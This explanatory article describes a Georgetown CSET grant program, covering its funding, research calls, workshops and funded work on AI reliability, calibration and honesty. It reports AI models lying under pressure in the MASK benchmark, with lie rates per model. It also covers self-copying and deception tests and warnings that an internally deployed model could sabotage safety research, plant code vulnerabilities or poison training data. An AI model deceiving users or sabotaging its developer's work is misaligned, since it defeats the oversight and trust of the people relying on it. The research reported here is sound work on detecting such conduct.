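# CSET's Foundational Research Grants: a Georgetown program that funds technical AI research for policymakers

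## What is the Foundational Research Grants program, and who pays for it?

Foundational Research Grants (FRG) is a grant program inside the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. FRG pays technical teams outside CSET to study questions about artificial intelligence that bear on policy and national security. CSET lists only nine grantees, mostly university researchers but also nonprofits such as the Python Software Foundation and the Center for AI Safety.

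CSET opened in early 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research organization of the US intelligence community. It set out to give officials technical analysis of new technologies, starting with AI and security, and later added biotechnology. Its analysts write reports, brief agencies and testify before Congress, while other staff translate Chinese technology documents and build public data tools. In an annual report marking its fifth year, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff and more than 250 reports since its founding.

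Most of CSET's research comes from its own staff, who include data scientists and machine learning researchers. FRG funds longer technical projects by outside specialists who would not otherwise be working for a Washington think tank. In its letter to supporters reviewing 2022, CSET says it launched FRG that year but does not give the month. The letter pairs FRG with another new effort, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of public data tools.

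### Purpose and areas of interest

FRG's stated purpose is to explore technical topics that relate to AI's long-term implications for national security, and so to shed light on questions of strategy and policy. CSET names four areas of interest:

- On AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system is safe enough for its intended use, FRG asks whether and how soon anyone will have methods that suit large, general-purpose systems.
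- On external scrutiny, the examination of a privately held AI system by people outside the company that built it, FRG asks how well privacy-preserving software and hardware features can protect a developer's secrets while outsiders look.
- On frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the current limit of what AI can do, FRG is interested in the risks and in the policy problems that regulators face.
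- On security and nonproliferation, FRG supports work that would help developers keep unauthorized people from reaching or using their systems.

The first of these shows why a policy center would pay for engineering research. CSET believes that existing assurance methods, developed for automated and autonomous systems, do not appear to suit the large deep learning systems now in use. If that is right, a law may require developers to certify such systems as safe before anyone knows how, and legislators would want to know whether solving the problem will take two years or twenty. FRG has asked researchers such questions through three public calls for ideas.

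Helen Toner directs the program, with support from Andrea Guerrero. Toner was on CSET's founding team and spent several years as director of strategy and foundational research grants.

### Workshops

CSET wrote in its 2023 report that FRG also hosts workshops for policymakers and technical experts, on topics such as managing risks from the most advanced AI systems. On July 12, 2023, CSET held a virtual roundtable with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which was running a series of such roundtables at the time. The event fits CSET's description of the workshops, so FRG was probably involved, although CSET credits it to the center as a whole.

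CSET published the conclusions as *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*. Participants broadly agreed that systems much more capable than the language models of 2023 would appear within a few years. The report identifies five ways developers were already extending those models: handling images and sound as well as text, using software tools, planning further ahead, remembering more, and working with other AI systems.

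Companies had begun to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves, help with weapons or deceive people. The report treats these tests as a productive first step that can at best give early warning. Several participants thought that industry carried too much of the responsibility for managing risk, and the report concludes that governments need enough technical expertise to support independent audits. Its policy options include reporting dangerous capabilities to oversight bodies, setting safety conditions in government purchasing, and reducing liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly.

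The next workshop, in May 2024, covered tool use and planning in AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions rather than only giving advice, as a chatbot would. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between agents and other software as a matter of degree, based on four properties: the complexity of the system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its ability to plan and adapt without instructions, and whether it acts directly or through a human user. For example, a program that breaks into a computer network by itself is more of an agent than a chatbot that coaches a human hacker.

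AI agents worked poorly in mid-2024. During the workshop, the organizers asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular branch library in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues attribute such failures to errors accumulating over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. Modest gains in reliability per step can therefore make long tasks feasible quite suddenly, which is a reason to prepare before the products work well.

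The participants discussed three ways to prepare. Researchers could better measure agents' abilities and effects. Developers could build in technical guardrails, though a feature that lets an overseer see an agent's activity may also expose its user's private data. Lawyers would have to work out how existing doctrine applies, for instance when liability depends on a state of mind that a program may not have.

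CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) is slightly inconsistent about who ran this event. It lists the program as a co-host in the FRG entry, but calls the event a CyberAI workshop in the entry for CyberAI, the center's team on AI and cybersecurity. The event appears to have been a joint effort, since the organizers were Toner from FRG, John Bansemer and Kyle Crichton from CyberAI, and two junior fellows.

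FRG's role in a third workshop is less certain. In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop lasting a day and a half, where researchers, forecasters, officials and employees of frontier AI companies discussed the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) names CSET as the host, as does CSET's annual report for that year. Toner co-organized the workshop, and its subject is close to that of FRG's latest call, internal deployment (a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before public release). A connection is plausible, but CSET has not described the workshop as an FRG event.

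Its findings still matter for FRG's agenda. The participants agreed that companies already use their newest models, often before releasing them to the public, to build the next ones, and that a runaway acceleration is possible and warrants preparation. They disagreed sharply about how likely it is. Some expected rapid progress toward near-complete automation, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works. They still want more data, since almost all current evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

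### Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded CSET's launch (Muehlhauser, 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). It awarded $55 million over five years in January 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*).

Three more awards followed. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy added $8 million in general support, which a grantee can spend across its work. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a second general-support award of $38.92 million over three years. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main backers. Alongside that award, Open Philanthropy gave $3.33 million over three years for a biosecurity project on dual-use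 research, meaning biology that can be used for harm as well as good.

The four awards total $105.25 million. The last two total $42.25 million, which matches the $42 million increase that CSET announced when it called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The August 2021 general support award was about $13 million a year. By comparison, the Hewlett Foundation, another of CSET's larger donors, gave $275,000 for twelve months in its October 2024 grant, *Georgetown University*.

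None of the four awards mentions FRG. The 2019 award paid for the launch of the whole center, the two general-support grants let CSET decide how to divide the money (with a stated emphasis on security and AI), and only the biosecurity grant was for a named project. The August 2021 award may well have paid for FRG's first grants, since FRG started in 2022, within the award's three-year term. This is an inference from the dates, as CSET has other donors and general support is pooled with the rest of its budget.

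FRG's budget and its share of Open Philanthropy's money are not public. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* comes closest to giving a figure, crediting Toner with leading a "multimillion dollar technical grantmaking function". That implies at least $2 million, presumably over several years, but gives no upper limit.

### The program's status since 2025

CSET's report on 2024 has a separate entry for FRG. It covers the agents workshop, a new group of grantees chosen at the end of the year, and a test in which the grantee OpenMined helped the UK government examine an Anthropic model. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has no FRG entry. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the program is declining, because the same report also dropped the separate entry for the Emerging Technology Observatory, whose tools continued under the data team.

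The change in CSET's donor lists is harder to dismiss. In 2023 CSET listed Open Philanthropy at $100 million or more. A year later it listed the funder at $10 million or more, but that was now the top bracket, so the lower figure doesn't show that funding fell. Unlike the earlier lists, the 2025 list covers only gifts made that year, and it names neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving. Its largest donors, at $1 million or more each, are Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. No later award to CSET from its old main funder has come to light.

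After the 2021 increase, CSET announced a total of more than $100 million in funding for the years up to 2025. In 2023 Dewey Murdick, then its director, wrote of a plan to diversify the center's funding. The 2025 list is consistent with that plan, and also with CSET's main funder reducing its support. It does not show whether CSET was still spending earlier Open Philanthropy money. The source of funding for FRG's next grants is unknown.

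Toner succeeded Murdick as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and by August 2026 CSET's *Helen Toner* page gave the title without the word "interim". Toner built FRG and now runs the whole center, which could protect the program or leave its director with little time for it. Toner's priorities for 2026 include more work on the security and governance of frontier AI, which is close to FRG's areas of interest, but Toner did not mention the program when listing them.

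CSET has not announced the program's closure. In July 2026, FRG's page still listed the call on internal deployment as in progress and Toner and Guerrero as staff, and in August CSET still listed the program among its initiatives. These pages suggest that CSET has not ended the program, but they may be out of date and are weak evidence of how active it is.

### The dispute over the funder's influence

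Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET adds to a wider complaint about AI policy in Washington. Critics argue that a single grantmaker with strong views about catastrophic risks from AI has funded so much of the expert advice there that officials may mistake its priorities for the independent judgment of experts in the field.

Open Philanthropy's own words can support the complaint in CSET's case. In 2019 it explained that it wanted policymakers to take the risk of accidents and arms races more seriously, and that national security circles were often too focused on technological superiority. It valued Matheny partly for being unusually attentive to such risks, and wrote that if Matheny left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET and its "alignment with" the center's plans. Open Philanthropy had a view of what good advice would contain and chose a leader who seemed likely to give it.

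In the same document, Open Philanthropy listed among its worries that CSET might do harm by drawing premature regulation to AI, which is hard to square with the simple charge that a donor was buying alarm. Matheny did leave, and the largest of the later awards came when Murdick was leading the center. Murdick argued that the funding left researchers free to choose important topics because it did not tie them to short-term deliverables. Long-term general support does give a donor less influence over any single report than project grants would, but Murdick's argument does not address the greater influence it gives the donor over the institution, which has to think about renewal.

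CSET's *Funding Policy* states that the center bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its staff's own sense of where analysis would help, and that it does not lobby. Employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these interests in an internal register, reviews them regularly, and can require a disclosure in a report or take someone off a project. These rules are sensible for individual conflicts, but they do not address a main funder's subtler effect on which subjects an institution considers important, and they set out no procedure for choosing FRG's grantees.

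Toner worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy, before studying Chinese AI in Beijing and joining CSET. FRG's interest in frontier risk and assurance fits Open Philanthropy's program on potential risks from advanced AI. This overlap could equally be explained by Open Philanthropy steering FRG or by it backing people who shared views Toner already held. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because none of the grant pages gives Open Philanthropy a say over FRG's topics or recipients. It would not satisfy a critic who objects to the funder choosing like-minded people in the first place.

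The newer donors present a more ordinary conflict of interest. Google.org was one of CSET's two largest donors in 2025, Apple and Nvidia gave smaller sums that year, and Microsoft appears on the longer list of donors. FRG funds research into how outsiders can check on AI companies, so part of the center's money now comes from firms with a commercial stake in what that research finds.

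## What research has the program asked for, and how does that differ from other funders?

FRG has published three calls for research ideas, each on a single topic. The first, in 2023, was about assurance for general-purpose AI. The second, in 2024, was about how developers release frontier models, and the latest is about the risks of models that developers use inside their own companies.

### Assurance for general-purpose AI

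In CSET's 2023 *Call for research ideas*, FRG asked how feasible it will be to assure deep learning systems as they become more general and work in more open-ended settings. CSET suspected that these systems would be harder to assure than smaller ones. Engineers can assure a small component that does one job in one context, such as a camera system that checks bottles on a production line, because they can state the conditions it will meet and test it thoroughly under them. A large language model may be used as a tutor, a coding assistant and a personal assistant, and nobody can list in advance what users will ask of it. Methods for assuring traditional software don't transfer easily either, because machine learning models have a very different structure.

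FRG let applicants argue that the gap exists and will persist, that fairly simple extensions of existing techniques will probably close it, that closing it will take new approaches, or that there is no gap. CSET wanted to know whether there is a clear path to using general-purpose systems where safety is critical, or whether policymakers should assume that such use will be unwise for the foreseeable future.

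Some suggested topics were forecasts. Applicants could compare the likely reliability of general-purpose systems in 10 or 20 years with today's standards for safety-critical systems, giving a best guess and a best case. They could also take a known flaw, such as a chatbot's habit of inventing facts, and ask whether it is a temporary problem of a young technology or a fundamental weakness of such systems. These forecasts are useful to officials but hard to check, because officials will make most of the relevant decisions before the forecast date.

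CSET also said it was less likely to fund work that raised the best score on an existing safety benchmark, assured one type of model or one narrow use, or surveyed existing methods. It would consider such work if the applicant tied it to the larger question. An official learns little from a higher benchmark score unless someone can explain why the same technique should still work on a larger and more general model.

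### Tools for releasing frontier models

In CSET's 2024 *Call for Research Ideas*, FRG asked for tools to help developers and outside observers judge how to release a frontier model responsibly. CSET objected that companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were working this out largely in private. Public tools would let outsiders hold these companies to account and help developers with less money make better decisions.

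The first strand of the call covered risk assessment before release. Developers cannot fully predict how people will use a general-purpose model, and the uncertainty depends on the form of release. A company that offers a model through its own servers can change the terms later, but it cannot take back an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. CSET pointed out that the companies with formal policies for scaling up their models safely did not plan to publish weights. Their policies therefore gave no guidance on when publishing weights would be responsible, and FRG was interested in funding work to provide it.

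FRG also asked for research on ways to release AI models that are neither fully open nor fully closed. CSET's examples included remote audits, in which outsiders examine a model without receiving a copy; methods that make a published model harder to retrain for harmful purposes; and "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model before others get it.

The last topic was monitoring models after release. According to CSET, monitoring in practice seemed neither solved for closed models nor impossible for open ones, although people often assume both. A company can monitor use of a closed model on its own servers, but some customers would rather it did not keep their data. A developer that has published its model's weights needs other ways to detect and respond to misuse.

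### Risks from internal deployment

The latest call is titled *Risks from internal deployment of frontier AI models*. CSET does not link any of its listed grantees to it. The call appears in Grantable's grant directory, in an entry titled *Foundational Research Grants* that was last updated on May 23, 2025, so FRG had probably opened the call by then. The entry gives a maximum of $1 million, which would be a third more than the earlier limit, but that figure comes only from the directory.

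If that date is right, the call had been running for at least 14 months by July 2026, far longer than the three or four months FRG allowed for each earlier round. FRG may have extended it or chosen projects without updating its page.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, may have received a grant under the internal deployment call. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names CSET among the principal supporters behind the organization's 2025 funding. FRG is the most likely source of CSET's money because it is the CSET program that pays for outside technical research. FAR.AI is not on FRG's list of nine grantees, so if the money did come from FRG, the list is incomplete. The only evidence connecting the funding to the internal deployment call is that the timing fits.

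The subject has become more pressing since the call appeared. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published voluntarily. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. AI led 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

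In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model used internally by its developer could do damage that outlasts its use, by skewing safety research, planting vulnerabilities in code, or poisoning the data used to train its successors. They want developers to disclose, among other things, how long models run without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The more sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted third parties.

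California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that both laws attach duties to "extensive" internal use without defining it, and that regulators cannot check the summaries because the laws don't require companies to send the underlying data. A company could also retrain a model every day, with each change too small to trigger a disclosure under its own criteria, and end the quarter with a much more capable system. Technical researchers could work out how to measure such changes and how an outsider could verify a company's account of them.

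### Award terms and selection

In both 2023 and 2024, FRG offered up to $750,000 per project. The lead researcher had to be based at an institution of higher education or a nonprofit research organization, which ruled out companies. Projects in the first round could last 6 to 24 months and had to end by December 2025. The 2024 document gives the minimum length as three months in one place and six in another. That year FRG also invited non-technical analysis and much smaller requests, such as funding for a position paper.

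CSET capped indirect costs, the shared expenses such as buildings and administration that a university charges to each project, at 10% of an award. The more natural reading of CSET's wording is that the 10% applies to the whole award, in which case a full grant allows $75,000 for indirect costs and leaves $675,000 for the research. If it applies to the direct costs alone, the limit is about $68,200.

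The 2023 selection had four stages. One example CSET gave of a suitable topic was whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, could help assure general-purpose systems.

1. By August 1, the professor sends an expression of interest of one to two pages. It names the staff, host institution, rough cost and duration, then gives up to 200 words each to the goals and the approach. The longest part, at up to 300 words, explains why the work is relevant to the call.
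2. If FRG is interested, the professor develops the idea with its leadership in one to three informal calls by September 12.
3. FRG then invites a proposal of four to six pages, due on October 24, with milestones and a budget.
4. Reviewers judge the proposal on relevance and technical merit, and FRG makes its selections by December 5.

The process takes 18 weeks, but FRG planned to finish the 2024 round in about 13, mostly by shortening the discussions and the final review. Applicants rejected in the first stage lose only a day or two of work. The calls let FRG steer a technical project toward a policy question before anyone writes a full proposal, but they also give a small staff a lot of influence over what gets funded. CSET does not say who the reviewers are.

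### How a negative result can help

FRG aims to reduce policymakers' uncertainty by funding research that answers technical questions. In 2023, CSET described the underlying goal as helping decision-makers understand the prospects for assurance. A negative result can therefore be as useful as a new method. For instance, legislators with good evidence that certification is decades away can avoid writing a law that depends on it.

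Negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher can show that a method works by demonstrating it, but one method's failure is little evidence that untried methods would fail too. A convincing negative answer has to explain why a whole class of methods will fail. The answer also has to reach someone who can act on it, and CSET is well placed for that because its staff already brief officials.

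The 2024 call fits this account less well, because CSET said it wanted new tools and frameworks rather than just commentary on release decisions. A tool can be useful to a developer or an auditor even if no policymaker hears of it, and officials usually learn very little from a tool that fails.

### Comparison with four other funders

Several larger funders also pay for technical work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, chosen mainly to address the risk that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them. Schmidt Sciences wants its 2026 program to produce general scientific knowledge about why frontier models misbehave and how to measure and control them.

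The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, focuses more on the places where people use AI. Its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* includes projects on healthcare, telecom networks and high-hazard industries. The fourth funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund supports independent safety research and evaluations, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

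| Program | Size of grants | Who can receive them | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRG, 2023 and 2024 calls | Up to $750,000 | Universities and nonprofit research organizations | CSET's budget; donors to FRG not stated |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical call | Typically $50,000 to $5 million; about $40 million planned in all | Academics, including graduate students, and research nonprofits, new or existing | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
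| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000; 20 awards | Universities, businesses, nonprofits and public bodies | UK government |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million shared by 11 grantees in the latest round | Universities, nonprofits and companies | Four AI companies and several philanthropic donors |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 program | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million | Individuals, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

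FRG's grants are of ordinary size for the field, with a maximum well above the British program's and not far below Schmidt Sciences' lower tier. FRG is stricter about who can apply than the British program and the AI Safety Fund, since both have funded companies. Its 10% limit on indirect costs is not unusual. Schmidt Sciences has the same limit, and Open Philanthropy applies the same percentage to direct costs.

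The AI Safety Fund has the most obvious conflict of interest, because some of its money comes from the companies whose models its grantees study. FRG has a weaker conflict now that technology companies are among CSET's donors.

Like FRG, Schmidt Sciences values negative results. It tells applicants that proposals often fail because they do not explain what anyone would learn if the project failed. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from Schmidt Sciences, also includes a question close to FRG's first call: what evidence would justify relying on a safety test outside the settings where researchers tried it?

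The clearer difference is the intended reader. Schmidt Sciences judges a project by what it would add to the science, while FRG wants results that help officials make decisions about AI and national security. The UK AI Security Institute also wants its grants to inform government, but it concentrates on the sectors that use AI rather than on the models. The institute's selection process was much more formal than FRG's. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice.

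The US government may soon have a program more like FRG. The NSF, the main federal funder of basic science, and the defense research agency DARPA started AI Forge in 2026 to direct university research toward AI problems in national security. They plan to revise the list of problems every six months, more often than FRG has issued calls.

### Overlap with Open Philanthropy's own grants

Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder for years while also funding technical safety research directly. Its requests overlap most with FRG's in two calls other than its technical one. In a call on AI governance, Open Philanthropy offered to fund work on model evaluations, the security of model weights, and ways for companies to be transparent without exposing private data. Another call, on evaluations, covered audits and outside access to models, and was open to companies as well as universities and nonprofits.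 These subjects cover much of what FRG wants to know about external scrutiny and security. FAR.AI lists both CSET and Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, as supporters.

A skeptic could reasonably ask whether passing the money through a second grantmaker, FRG, adds much besides administrative costs. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If all nine of FRG's listed grantees had received $750,000, the total would be $6.75 million, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. Coefficient Giving can also move faster. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation, while FRG's quickest planned round took three months.

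One argument for FRG is that Coefficient Giving could easily overlook a $300,000 study of whether some assurance method will still work in ten years, because it is making larger grants and says in the same document that staff time is the main limit on its work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call also set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, a category that would include some of the arguments FRG invited in 2023. CSET's staff talk to officials regularly, so they may be better at spotting which technical uncertainty is holding up a decision. And if CSET now pays for FRG from other donations, the program is no longer just another way to distribute Coefficient Giving's money.

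The defense is stronger for some of FRG's calls than for others. In the 2023 call, FRG put a policymaker's question to engineers, which a policy center can do better than a general funder of safety research. Many of the tools in the 2024 call would have suited Open Philanthropy's governance or evaluation programs, so FRG's contribution there depends more on what CSET does with the results. Internal deployment is a better fit for FRG because regulators already receive reports on it that they cannot check.

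## What has it funded on the reliability, honesty and security of AI systems?

Four of the nine grantees on CSET's list have worked on whether AI systems are reliable, honest and secure. FRG chose at least two of them before the first deadline of its 2023 assurance call. The Python Software Foundation announced its funding that June, and a Stanford team published its results in July.

### Five measures of reliability

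Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University received a grant to study the progress and outlook for AI reliability. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, tested more than 500 image classifiers and acknowledged FRG's support. The classifiers did one of three jobs: naming animals in photos from wildlife cameras, identifying land use in satellite images, or spotting breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on five properties:

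- Ordinary accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images of the same kind as the training images.
- Robustness to changed conditions compares accuracy on, say, images from a different hospital with ordinary accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.
- Robustness to attack makes the same comparison after someone has altered the pixels very slightly in order to cause mistakes.
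- Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.
- Detection of unfamiliar inputs is the ability to flag images that have nothing to do with the task, such as a satellite photo sent to the animal classifier.

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for the five properties. Corso and colleagues gave each property equal weight, although they thought the weights should depend on the use. A model with perfect scores on four properties and no resistance to attack would therefore still get 0.8, which would be a poor guide for anyone whose model might be attacked.

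The team then tested whether models that did well on one property tended to do well on the others. They first subtracted the average for each family of techniques, to compare models built in similar ways. For most pairs of properties, one score explained less than 20% of the variation in the other. The main exception was that, on all three tasks, models more robust to changed conditions also tended to be better calibrated.

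Some techniques nevertheless improved several properties at once. Combining the outputs of several models raised the best overall score by an average of 0.12 over the best standard model, and adapting a large pre-trained model raised it by about 0.08. Only training on deliberately altered images gave consistent protection against attack, but it made training about ten times slower and reduced ordinary accuracy on the wildlife photos.

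A purchasing rule that requires only accuracy therefore does little to ensure the other four properties. Corso and colleagues set no thresholds for how much reliability is enough, because acceptable failure rates vary so much. Aviation can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while doctors accept far more risk when the alternative is also dangerous.

The study is also limited to 2023 methods on narrow image tasks. It compares techniques but does not forecast when general-purpose systems will be reliable enough for critical uses, which was the question in FRG's first call. Corso and colleagues did find that temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, usually improved calibration without harming anything else. That finding has carried over to language models, and FRG's next grantee in this area tested the same adjustment on chatbots' answers.

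### Confidence in a language model's answers

Suppose a language model gives 100 answers and reports 80% confidence in each. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of them will be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who trusts the reported confidence will check too few answers.

Users can't tell from calibration alone which answers to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users find the 20% of answers that are wrong. The model also needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

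Tim G. J. Rudner, then at New York University, received a grant to study uncertainty in language models. Rudner's homepage lists the award as $700,000 in June 2024, close to FRG's maximum. No amounts were found for the other three grants in this section.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), whose senior author is Rudner, acknowledges FRG's support. The researchers had a model answer each question ten times and used a second model to group the answers that meant the same thing. For example, a model asked whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare may answer "Shylock" or "Shylock in Merchant of Venice", which belong in one group. The simplest of the seven measures they compared defines confidence as the group's share of the answers, so if eight out of ten answers mean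 Shylock, the model's confidence in Shylock is 80%.

That share depends on a setting called temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A higher *T* makes the probabilities more even, so repeated answers differ more and confidence in any one meaning falls. Earlier researchers had fixed *T* at 0.5 or 1. Lamb and colleagues instead used a set of questions with known answers to find the best value for each model.

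The adjustment improved both calibration and discrimination. One measure of discrimination is how often a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 50%. When the model Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions about a supplied passage, the score was 57% at a temperature of 1, 67% at 0.5 and 78% at the tuned temperature. On trivia questions, the tuned temperature scored 85%, only two points higher than 0.5, and on a third set of questions a fixed temperature sometimes did slightly better than the tuned one.

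Tuning a single temperature also generally beat a more elaborate method that sets a different temperature for every word. Lamb and colleagues think the elaborate method wastes its flexibility on filler words, while a single temperature has to reflect the uncertainty of the whole answer.

Short answers are the easy case, because they are usually either right or wrong. For answers of about 500 words, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, developed a different test, also with FRG's support. A model that knows a subject should tell much the same story each time, while a model that is making things up should wander. The method has three steps:

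1. The model answers the same prompt several times.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, which works like an arrow whose direction represents the answer's meaning.
3. A formula measures how far apart the arrows point. The result is 0 if they all point the same way and 1 if each is at right angles to all the others.

The formula starts from a table of similarities between every pair of answers, with each entry divided by the number of answers, *N*. If the table's eigenvalues (numbers that summarize its structure) are λ₁ to λ_N, the score is −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ / log *N*. For example, two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 0.47.

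This score predicted factual accuracy better than any rival method that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. Scoring a batch of 20 answers took 1.8 seconds, while the leading alternative, which compares answers claim by claim, took 302 seconds. A language model judged accuracy by checking each statement against Wikipedia, and its verdicts matched those of other models between 76% and 91% of the time.

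An agency could use such a score to decide which AI-written reports need a full fact-check. But the score does not show which claim is wrong, and it fails when a model repeats the same falsehood every time. It was less informative for GPT 4.1 Mini, whose style stayed uniform even in wrong answers, than for the two small open-weight models in the study. The method will become less useful if newer models are even more uniform.

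*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains a deeper limit on all such methods to policymakers. Engineers can calibrate a system in the laboratory, but nobody can guarantee that it will stay calibrated when conditions change. For example, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco may be confidently wrong in a Boston snowstorm. Some statistical methods offer guarantees, but only if new data resemble the old, and that is least likely where a warning matters most. Lamb and colleagues tuned and tested each model on separate parts of the same question set, so their results don't show how well a tuned temperature would work when conditions change.

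A rule requiring chatbots to display their confidence would therefore be feasible for short factual answers, but officials could not treat the displayed number as a safety guarantee.

The explainer, published in the same month as the award, does not credit the grant. It describes Rudner as a non-resident fellow at CSET, and its other author, Toner, directs FRG. These ties are not evidence of unfair selection, but they are a reason for CSET to say who reviews proposals.

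### Telling a lie from a mistake

FRG gave the Center for AI Safety a grant to work on measuring and mitigating AI deception. Better calibration helps with honest mistakes, but not with a model that answers correctly when asked directly and falsely when it has a reason to mislead.

The center's MASK benchmark, built with the data company Scale AI, closely fits that description (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). Neither FRG nor CSET appears in the paper's acknowledgments, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the grant funded the benchmark.

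Each of MASK's 1,500 test cases concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to misstate the fact, for example by giving it the job of defending an employer's record. The researchers then ask about the fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

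| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Accurate and honest |
| 4% | 4% | Inaccurate but honest |
| 11.4% | 4% | Accurate belief, but a lie |
| 4% | 11.4% | Inaccurate belief, and a lie |

The last row counts as a lie even though the model ends up stating the truth, because Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something you don't believe in order to make someone else believe it.

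Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten prominent models. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. GPT-4o lied in 45%. Evasive answers did not count as lies, and none of the ten models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to be less honest. The scoring may account for some of the difference in honesty, because the benchmark counts a model as lying only if it has a consistent belief, and smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs.

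Two checks suggest that MASK does detect dishonesty. When people labeled a sample of 150 cases by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones 86% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier answer had been honest, and its replies matched the benchmark's label in 84% of the clear cases.

Many of the prompts tell the model to play a part, so a model that drafts a misleading press release on request may be following instructions rather than showing a tendency to deceive its user. Ren and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but they did not test separately for intent. The results are better evidence of how easily someone can use a model to deceive others than of whether it would lie for its own purposes.

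The work also tested two ways to reduce lying, which had modest results and came nowhere near eliminating it. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of two older Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points. Adjusting the models' internal activity to resemble that of an honest model raised it by 7 and 13 points.

Policymakers have reason to be wary when a developer offers a high score on a factual test as proof of honesty, since the score may only show that the model knows more. The lie rates are out of date because they describe models from early 2025 and before, and no MASK scores for 2026 models were found. But researchers have kept using the test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses its pressure prompts to evaluate another way of making models more honest.

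### Malicious code in a public software library

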